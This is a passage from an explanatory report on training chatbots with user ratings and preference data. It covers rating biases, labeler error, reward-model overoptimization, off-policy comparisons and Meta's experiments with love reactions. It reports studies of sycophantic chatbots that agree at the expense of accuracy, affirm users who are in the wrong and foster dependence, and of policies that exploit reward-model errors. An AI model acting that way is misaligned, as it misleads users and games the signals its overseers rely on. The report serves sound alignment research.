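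The ratio of likes to dislikes also depends on what people are doing. Nie and colleagues found that it differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. For example, a user might click thumbs-up when a romantic character says "I missed you too", while another might click thumbs-down when a picture of a bicycle shows three wheels. Here too, a classifier can learn which topics go with satisfied users instead of which answers are good.

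This shortcut can look like skill at judging answers. Suppose role-play and image generation each supply half of the ratings, and 90 percent of the role-play ratings are positive, compared with 60 percent of the image ratings. Given one liked and one disliked answer chosen at random, a classifier that knows only the type of use, and guesses when both answers come from the same type, picks the liked one 70 percent of the time. That is close to the 72 percent accuracy of the InstructGPT reward models. But those models had to choose between answers to the same prompt, and on that task this classifier would be right only half the time.

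Finally, users' satisfaction with earlier turns affects how they rate later ones. For example, a character writes an excellent packing list for Lisbon. The user replies, "You're amazing! What time is it there when it's noon in New York?" and the character gets the time wrong by an hour. A classifier can more easily predict a good rating from the praise than check the answer, which requires knowing the time difference. Nie and colleagues found that their classifiers relied too much on the mood of earlier turns and too little on the latest reply. Every possible reply to the Lisbon question follows the same praise, so a score based on the praise can't help the developer choose between them.

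Han and colleagues found a different problem in their model of love reactions, which sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. If a user asks how to read a partner's private messages and the assistant declines, the refusal protects the partner, but the user is the one who rates it and is unlikely to send a heart. Filtering such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Better data cleaning can't fully solve this problem, because the missing heart accurately reflects the user's displeasure.

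### Approval of answers that flatter

Users may also like answers that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. Every participant had to rate the answers, so the results don't depend on which users choose to give ratings.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues 2025, an earlier version of the paper). People who talked to the affirming version rated its answers 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They also felt 25 percent more in the right and were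 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves as someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. These participants also gave higher ratings to replies that took their side. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read a supportive reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had read a critical one.

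These experiments compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the other side, without a neutral version, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect users' dislike of being criticized. The affirming chatbot may also sometimes have been right in the live conversations, since the researchers had only the participant's account of the conflict.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with three versions given different instructions. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful, and the most sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of accuracy. They then asked each version factual questions and repeatedly pushed it toward a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct 82 percent of the time, the default version 60 percent and the most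 sycophantic version 9 percent.

Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions. Their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the objective version and 4.41 with the default. They also rated the objective version as less respectful. Their ratings of the default and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. Accuracy and satisfaction come from separate tasks, so the participants weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods. But a developer who looked only at the ratings would have rejected the objective version, which was best at keeping its correct answers, and would have had little reason to prefer the default to the sycophantic version, which almost always gave way.

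Some evidence also suggests that people can tire of flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the default. They also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, but the researchers found that greater sycophancy did not explain this preference. The researchers suggest that companies may already have tuned their models to the level of agreement users like.

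Both results are consistent with users approving less of a chatbot that is less agreeable than they are used to, but not approving more of one that is more agreeable. Ratings would then discourage disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. This is only mildly reassuring, because the usual level of agreement is already high. In Naveed and Fain's tests of agreement with a user's stated opinion, the default version scored between 72 and 80 percent, while a neutral model would score 50 percent.

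### Harm that appears after the rating

A rating can reflect only what the user knows when giving it. Suppose two users ask whether they may deduct the cost of a home office from their taxes. Both get clear, confident answers, but one answer is wrong. Neither user can tell, so the two answers are equally likely to get a thumbs-up. The user with the wrong answer learns of the mistake when the tax office writes a year later, long after the rating was added to the training data. If the wrong answer also said the deduction was larger, users may even have preferred it. Training a classifier on a billion such ratings would only make it more precise at predicting which answers users prefer.

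*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that ran long enough for such a difference to emerge. The researchers assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 conversations over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than the other groups did, and felt better afterward.

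Over the same three weeks, the people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. They had also picked topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. But a developer who saw only the ratings after each conversation would have concluded that the sycophantic chatbot was better.

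In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Ratings from a live product show a similar gap. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 interactions that Claude's users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that others are conspiring against them and scripting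 every message a user sends to a romantic interest.

For all three kinds of risk, interactions the classifier flagged as moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average. The same pattern appeared across topics, so subject matter doesn't explain it.

The results differed in the few cases where the text suggested that harm had already happened. Users who had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its value judgments often expressed regret, and they gave a thumbs-up much less often than average. Users who had come to believe something false gave a thumbs-up more often than average. This is what one would expect if ratings reflect only the harm that users have noticed.

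Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who hand over decisions to a chatbot may also be more attached to it and rate all its replies generously. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, even the most common type of severe case, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

### The weaknesses of paid labelers

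Paid labelers also make mistakes. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared their own choices with those of their crowdworkers in 2022, the two groups agreed about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

A rough calculation shows how much error this could imply. Suppose one answer in every pair really is better, and a researcher and a crowdworker each pick it with probability $p$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

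$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.75. Each of them would be wrong on a quarter of the pairs. The 73 percent agreement among OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers would correspond to a $p$ of about 0.84. In reality some disagreements are matters of taste, with no wrong side. People can also agree because they share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, in which case the calculation makes them look too accurate.

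To measure how much this disagreement matters, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies, then trained a reward model on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. Training raised the model's accuracy against single judgments only from 59.0 to 60.2 percent, but raised it from 66.8 to 71.0 percent on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Noise in the single judgments hid most of the improvement. A developer can find and reduce such noise by paying several people to judge the same pair. Developers can't check users' clicks this way, because each user usually sees a different answer in a different conversation.

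Labelers, like users, usually rate answers before the consequences appear. A labeler who reads a wrong tax answer doesn't see the letter the tax office later sends the user, although the developer can pay the labeler to look up the rule. Labelers must also guess what the user wanted, and Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. A labeler might mark down a two-word reply that was exactly what a user in a hurry needed.

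Judgments made under guidelines may still avoid some of the bias in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies overall, so the reward model did not favor such replies, as users appeared to, but did not select against them either.

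### Whether users come back

Meta's data on retention (whether people keep using a product) support taking user reactions seriously. Han and colleagues examined how new users' reactions on their first day using Meta AI related to whether they were active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for factors including how many prompts each person sent and how often they generated images. The last column below applies the results to a hypothetical group in which 30 percent of people would otherwise return.

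| First-day reactions, 10 percentage points higher | Change in the odds of returning | Share returning, if otherwise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Love | +8% | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% | 28.5% |

All three associations are statistically significant and in the hoped-for direction, so reactions are more than random clicks. But people who enjoy talking to chatbots may both send more hearts and come back more often, whatever the quality of the answers. So the regression can't show that changing the model to earn more hearts would bring more people back.

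Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive a heart, so a difference of 10 percentage points is also about 100 times the usual rate. Even if the association were entirely causal and the ratio counted hearts per message, doubling the rate to 0.2 percent would raise the odds of returning by less than a tenth of a percent. Hearts may reflect a much wider satisfaction, but in that case a model could learn to elicit hearts without increasing that satisfaction.

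Retention has advantages as a standard. It covers everyone who uses the product, including the great majority who never click a reaction. Coming back also takes more effort than a click, and it happens later, when some people will have discovered that the advice they got was bad.

But people also return to things that are bad for them. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to go back to the chatbot that made them less inclined to apologize. By the end of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. A company that judged its models by return visits would count both results as successes. It might also count some of its best answers as failures, since someone who has settled a dispute with a landlord has one less reason to come back. Two weeks is also too short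 for many mistakes to come to light, including the one about the home office.

Retention is also hard to train on. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, and signals that don't depend on particular responses, can be much harder to model than love reactions. A user who returns on the tenth day may have read dozens of answers by then, and the log doesn't show which of them led the user to return.

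## Why preference data goes out of date when the model changes

Even a rating free of these biases describes an answer from one version of the model. Data is on-policy if it was generated by the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy if it came from an earlier version or a different model. Users can rate only what the released model wrote, so their ratings become off-policy as soon as the developer starts changing that model. Labelers' comparisons go out of date in the same way, but the developer can order new ones.

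### How training moves away from the data

Suppose the fine-tuned model answers the question about boiling an egg in one to five sentences. Labelers usually prefer the longer answers because they give separate times for soft and hard eggs. A reward model can predict these choices fairly well from length alone. Reinforcement learning then makes longer answers more likely, and soon the policy writes ten sentences, then thirty. No labeler saw a thirty-sentence answer, so nothing in the data contradicts the pattern that longer is better, and the reward model scores that answer very highly.

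In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as their example. They had seen models trained in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

When answers differ from those in its training data, a reward model scores some too high and others too low. These errors don't cancel out, because reinforcement learning favors high scores, so overrated answers become more common and underrated ones less common.

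### Where true quality peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before this happens. Measuring true quality with human judgments would have taken too many labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

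The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate at which optimization improves the answers and $\beta$ is the rate at which the reward model's errors take over. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. At $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance, all of the improvement is gone.

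The table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and assumes that the smaller reward model's score rises by 1 for each unit of distance.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 12.0 | 0.07 |
| 14 | 196 | 14.0 | −0.78 |

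A developer who watched only the reward model's score would see steady progress down the table, even though the answers at a distance of 14 are worse than they were before reinforcement learning began.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons also improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the curve, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

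The problem also occurs in training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

The formula is a fit to experiments, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably fails very close to the starting point. They tested a related formula more severely, for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. They chose that formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model labels every pair consistently. Real labelers make mistakes and disagree, so real training could go wrong sooner.

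*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier work for mostly taking the reward model as given, without examining how far the language model can change before the preference data no longer supports the reward model's scores. A company with a store of old comparisons needs to know that limit in practice.

### Why old answers push training the wrong way

A developer might try to skip the reward model and train directly on a log of old answers and their ratings. The formula for the policy gradient, the direction in which reinforcement learning adjusts the weights, explains why this goes wrong. Leaving out the KL penalty, it is

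$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The advantage $A(x,y)$ is the answer's reward minus the average reward the policy currently earns on that prompt. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that makes the answer more likely. Training therefore makes better-than-average answers more common and the rest rarer. The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means the answers must come from the current policy.

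Suppose a model can answer the egg question in three ways, and training has already improved it a good deal.

| Answer | Reward | Share of old policy's answers | Share of current policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 80% | 10% |
| Plain | 1 | 15% | 30% |
| Detailed | 2 | 5% | 60% |

A plain answer gets a reward of 1. That was 0.75 above the old policy's average reward of 0.25, but it is 0.5 below the current policy's average of 1.5, so training should now make plain answers rarer.

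If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, the push on each answer is its frequency times its advantage. In the old log, the push is 0.15 × 0.75, or +0.11, on the plain answer and 0.05 × 1.75, or +0.09, on the detailed answer. In the current policy's answers, the push is −0.15 on the plain answer and +0.30 on the detailed one. Training on the old log would therefore promote the plain answer, and by more than the detailed one. Collecting more answers from the old policy wouldn't correct this.

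PPO mostly avoids this error by generating new answers throughout training, but the reward model that scores them still learned from old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this generally makes the gradient estimate inconsistent after the first update. Even with unlimited comparisons from the old policy, it doesn't approach the correct value. No reward model can match human preferences everywhere, so training makes it accurate on answers like those in its data, and the best fit for the old policy's answers is usually not the best fit for the new policy's.

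### What importance weighting can repair

Statisticians have a standard correction for data from the wrong source, called importance weighting. It counts each old answer in proportion to how much more likely the new policy is to give it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right]$$

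In the egg example, a vague answer gets a weight of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, a plain answer gets a weight of 2, and a detailed one gets 12. With these weights, a log of 80 vague, 15 plain and 5 detailed old answers counts as 10, 30 and 60, which matches the current mix.

The correction removes the bias but adds noise. Five answers now hold more than half of the total weight, and the 100 old answers carry about as much information as 13 new ones, by the usual formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). A log of only 20 old answers has a 36 percent chance of containing no detailed answers, and reweighting cannot make up for missing ones.

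This problem is much worse for real answers, because the ratios for each token multiply together. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5 percent more likely, the answer's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. The weight for a comparison between two answers is the product of both answers' ratios.

Ackermann and colleagues retrained a reward model partway through reinforcement learning, using importance weighting on its original comparisons and no new labels. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model as the judge. On a summarization task, the share of summaries that the judge rated above reference summaries rose from 63 percent with ordinary PPO to 74 percent with two retrainings.

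However, the full weights were too noisy to use, so the team flattened them by raising them to the power of 0.001. This turns even a weight of 17,000 into 1.01, so the reward model was retrained on nearly the same data as before. The method also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with a single training run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the complete method reached 71.7 percent. Most of the gain may have come from the new KL penalty rather than from correcting for old data.

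Importance weighting also requires the old policy's probability for every answer. A company can compute these probabilities if it has kept the old model's weights, but usually not for comparisons collected from someone else's model. The method works best when the old and new policies are nearly the same. In Meta's system for training AI characters, Nie and colleagues used it to correct for small differences between the copy of the model that generated answers and the copy being trained.

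*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the latest policy's answers during training, and reports faster training and better results on new prompts. All these methods let a developer learn more from old judgments, but none can show what people would think of a kind of answer that nobody has judged.

### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The more direct remedy is to ask people about the new model's answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 and called it "iterated online RLHF". They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the existing ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks.

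The project produced three sets of helpfulness comparisons. About 44,000 came from the initial model, before any RLHF. Another 52,000 came from a system that usually wrote 16 answers and showed the one that an early reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 came from the weekly RLHF models.

To test whether the newer data was better and not just more plentiful, the researchers trained two policies on the same number of comparisons. One used only the first set, and the other used an equal mix of all three sets, about 15,000 comparisons from each. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. This is good evidence that fresh data helps, but the group of crowdworkers changed during the project and their work probably improved, so the newer comparisons may also have been made more carefully.

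The final reward model was 74 percent accurate on comparisons from the initial model, 70 percent on those from the second system, and 67 percent on those from the weekly models. The decline means that the comparisons became harder, because the difference between two good answers is small. It does not show a reward model going out of date, since all three figures come from one reward model that was trained on all three kinds of data.

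Meta reported the same effect of close calls in *Llama 2* (2023), its account of training a family of chat models. One of its reward models agreed with annotators on 81 percent of the pairs where they had called one answer "significantly better", but on only 55 percent of those where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. As a model improves, new comparisons therefore become harder to learn from, while old ones become less relevant.

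The formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much fresh comparisons help. If a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final true quality is $\beta d \log k$ higher than if they cover it in one round. With the invented values above, moving a distance of 8 gives a true quality of 1.35 in one round, 3.56 in two rounds of 4, and 5.78 in four rounds of 2.

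This calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. The researchers expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Fresh data also helps only with the errors that $\beta$ describes, which come mostly from moving beyond the reward model's data. It doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise in the reward model's scores, which is part of $\alpha$.

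Frequent retraining also risks narrowing the preference data, because a policy gives less varied answers after RLHF and labelers see fewer alternatives. If every answer about eggs has a cheerful opening, no comparison can show that people would prefer answers without one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the reward model's errors can then accumulate and become hard to correct. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by having crowdworkers talk to several versions of the model at once.

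### How fast reward models aged at Meta

Nie and colleagues reported how older reward models did on later data, which Bai and colleagues had not. In late 2024 they trained four successive reward models for Meta's AI characters, each on all the comparisons available by a certain date, and tested each one on every batch. The table shows how often each reward model picked the reply that annotators had preferred in live conversations with the characters.

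| Reward model's latest data | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October 18 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November 18 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 29 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September reward model was only about as accurate as guessing, which would be right half the time, on comparisons from less than four weeks later. Reward models did better on later batches in which annotators judged replies in recorded conversations, with 56 to 62 percent accuracy. This was still far below the 72 to 74 percent they reached on the newest batch in their own training data.

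The September reward model did no worse in December than in October. Its accuracy dropped suddenly, but it should have declined steadily if the only cause were the policy drifting steadily away from the data. This suggests that reward models learned a good deal that was specific to each batch. The characters, users and product features may also have changed along with the policy, and the test can't separate these causes. Changes in the instructions are a less likely explanation, because Nie and colleagues say they kept the annotation guidelines largely consistent. Whatever the cause, a company that kept using the September reward model would have been optimizing against a score almost unrelated to annotators' current preferences in live conversations.

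Prompts went out of date as well. Nie and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning of one partly trained model in two ways, using prompts from either the latest model's traffic or earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6 percent higher engagement depth (how much people used the characters, among those who used them at all) and 1.6 percent higher engagement breadth (how regularly people used them). Both metrics measure use rather than quality. The model being trained wrote new answers in both cases, so the age of the prompts alone made the difference.

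Prompts from a chat product go out of date faster than standalone questions because each one contains the whole conversation so far, including the old model's replies. Models tend to imitate the style of those replies. In another experiment at Meta, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They concluded that the policy had picked up emoji use from the conversations in its prompts and amplified it.

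Bai and colleagues' reward model also overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the newest policies. A significant part of the error arose because the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had helped to write, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the new policies.

### Why developers keep old comparisons

Old comparisons can still be useful alongside new ones. In Meta's table, the December reward model, trained on all four batches, was at least as accurate on the September comparisons as the September model had been, so the batches didn't contradict each other.

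Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of choosing the reward model's training data. They simulated four rounds of RLHF with a small policy of 410 million weights, using a larger reward model in place of human labelers. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They then trained the next reward model on the newest comparisons alone, on all comparisons collected so far, or on a mixed sample the size of one round's data.

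Using all the comparisons worked best, but by the fourth round that option had four times as much data as the others, so its advantage may come from quantity alone. The mixed sample is a fairer test of old data against new, and it did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. Old comparisons were therefore well worth adding, but replacing new ones with them brought little benefit.

For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also found that when each round continued from the previous round's policy, a better reward model often couldn't undo earlier over-optimization. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Results from such small simulated models can't show how many rounds would benefit a commercial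 chatbot.

Meta reached a similar compromise with Llama 2. The team warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when it isn't trained on the latest model's answers, so Meta collected new comparisons before each round of tuning. It also kept about 1.5 million public comparisons alongside 1.4 million of its own. None of the public comparisons included Llama 2's answers, and about a million came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta had planned to use them only until its own data arrived, but it saw no harm from keeping them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit.

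Training Llama 2 only on recent answers also made it worse at some tasks. The team fine-tuned each version on the model's own answers that the reward model scored highest, at first using only answers from the version before. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Such losses largely disappeared once the team added back the best answers from all earlier versions.

### When the base model changes

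Replacing the base model is a bigger change than another round of tuning, because the new model may know more, make different mistakes and write in a different style. The more closely a kind of data is tied to the old model's answers, the less of it remains useful.

Single-question prompts are the easiest to reuse with a new model, because people keep asking the same kinds of questions, such as how long to boil an egg. Long conversations are harder to reuse, since the old model wrote half of each one. The mix of prompts can also become outdated when a better model attracts new uses. For example, OpenAI's customers began writing instructions only after they had a model that followed them.

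Demonstrations also remain usable, because a good answer from a person doesn't depend on any model. They lose value when the new model can write equally good answers itself. The Llama 2 team checked 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those written by the team's annotators, so it spent more of its annotation effort on comparisons. Old demonstrations can do harm if they are poor. The same team got better results by setting aside millions of examples from other sources and using fewer, better ones from its own annotators. It eventually collected 27,540 of these.

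A comparison stays accurate after the model changes, but it may no longer be useful for training. If labelers preferred a detailed answer about eggs to a vague one in 2022, they would probably do so today. But a new model that never gives the vague answer has little to learn from that comparison. Comparisons between two good answers should stay useful for longer, though labelers also disagree about them most.

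Bai and colleagues' results suggest that comparisons can transfer between models of very different abilities. Nearly all of their comparisons involved answers from models with 52 billion weights, yet policies less than a fiftieth of that size also improved when trained with them, although some of those runs were unstable. But a developer with a new base model usually needs comparisons to transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one, and the old data contains few answers as good as the new model's.

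Meta's character team reused demonstrations and comparisons from the development of Llama 3.1, the model it had started from, to preserve general skills such as mathematics. To make the characters more engaging, it relied on reinforcement learning with recent traffic. The old data came from the same family of models, so its reuse doesn't show how well it would have worked for a different base model.

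An old reward model is harder to reuse than the comparisons it was trained on. The Llama 2 team built its reward models from versions of the chat model so that both had the same knowledge. Otherwise, the team warned, the reward model might favor made-up facts. A reward model built on an older base could not recognize a false claim about something that only the newer model had learned. The developer can train a new reward model on the old comparisons without paying for new labels, but it still needs data on the new model's answers, which the old comparisons don't include.

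Users' ratings of the old model don't cover the new model's answers. They can help developers choose questions to put to the new model, but until its release, a paid labeler or another model usually judges its answers.

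## Training on user reactions: Meta's experiments

Meta has published the two most detailed accounts of training deployed chatbots on their users' reactions, one about Meta AI and the other about the company's AI characters. Both teams could collect far more reactions than most developers can, and both tested the resulting models on live users.

### A classifier for love reactions

Han and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback. They chose to train on the heart reaction because it was plentiful enough, clearly positive, and associated with users coming back. They took the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, replaced its output layer with one that gives a single probability, and trained it to predict whether an answer would get a heart. The classifier's input was the answer and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

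Answers without a heart counted as zeros in training, even if the user liked them. Assuming that only pleased users send hearts,

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{pleased}) \times P(\text{heart} \mid \text{pleased})$$

Hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who gets a correct answer about sales tax may be just as pleased as someone who gets a kind word, but much less likely to send a heart. If pleased users were equally likely to send a heart whatever the answer, the zeros recorded for answers without one would do little harm, because the answers most likely to get a heart would also be the ones most likely to please.

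In ordinary traffic there are 999 answers without a heart for every one with a heart, so a classifier could be right 99.9 percent of the time by always predicting no heart. The team therefore raised the share of hearts in the training data from about 0.1 to 10 percent, which is called upsampling. This gives the classifier more to learn from, but it also inflates the probabilities. The training data has one heart for every 9 other answers instead of one for every 999, so the odds are 111 times too high. To get back to real traffic, one divides by 111:

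$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{1-p_{\text{real}}} = \frac{1}{111}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}}$$

| Classifier's probability of a heart | Equivalent in real traffic |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

A predicted probability of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1 in the training data but 1 to 111 in real traffic, or about 0.9 percent. The conversion never changes which of two answers scores higher, so a developer who only wants to pick the better answer can skip it.

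Two models with the same average score can receive hearts at different rates. Suppose one model scores 50 percent on every answer, and another scores 90 percent on half of its answers and 10 percent on the rest. Both average 50 percent, but the first would receive hearts on 0.9 percent of its answers and the second on 3.8 percent. Han and colleagues compared models by their average scores, so they needed to check those averages against real reactions.

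### Predicting live reactions

For this check, the team used ten candidate versions of the chat model, none trained to attract love reactions. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the team compared its average score with the change in love reactions in its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Ten models are a small sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong relationship.

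A company can use such a forecast to hold back a model that would earn fewer hearts, before any user sees it. Han and colleagues recommend doing this only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because their classifier mainly captures positive tone. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the classifier scored the answer with the heart higher 85 percent of the time, but it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

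Scoring a fixed set of prompts also leaves out how users adapt to a new model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to show how this can reverse a ranking. Two models both write a usable draft for 90 percent of routine emails, but the second model's drafts are more often excellent, so its users go on to ask for harder emails. The second model succeeds on 70 percent of those, compared with 30 percent for the first. But over two requests per user, the second model succeeds 81 percent of the time and the first 87 percent, because the second gets most of the hard requests.

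Random assignment therefore guarantees the same mix of requests only at the start of an A/B test. After that, each model influences what its users ask next. In Meta's ten comparisons, the results on fixed prompts closely matched those from the live tests, so this effect was either small or similar for all the candidates.

### What happened when the score became a reward

Han and colleagues then used the classifier's score to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They made three versions, each weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, with reward models for both trained on annotators' comparisons. The weight on the love classifier was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the moderate version and 0.3 for the aggressive one. At each step, the model generated four answers to a prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty.

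| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions in the A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The classifier's average score rose 18 percent for the moderate version and 33 percent for the aggressive one, somewhat more than love reactions did. Both differences are within the test's margin of error, so the classifier still predicted reactions fairly well after it became a training target.

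The team reports helpfulness losses of 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. The differences between the scores are easier to interpret. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which by the Bradley–Terry formula means that labelers would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52 percent. These figures are approximate, since the gap will vary from prompt to prompt, but they suggest a modest loss for the aggressive version and a very small one for the moderate version.

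Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point on prompts designed to provoke them. Tripling the weight on love reactions didn't raise violations further, so the table doesn't clearly show that more love reactions come with less safety. The researchers did find that love and safety generally conflicted, while love and helpfulness tended to go together.

Answers changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Their length barely changed. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone may be part of what people want.

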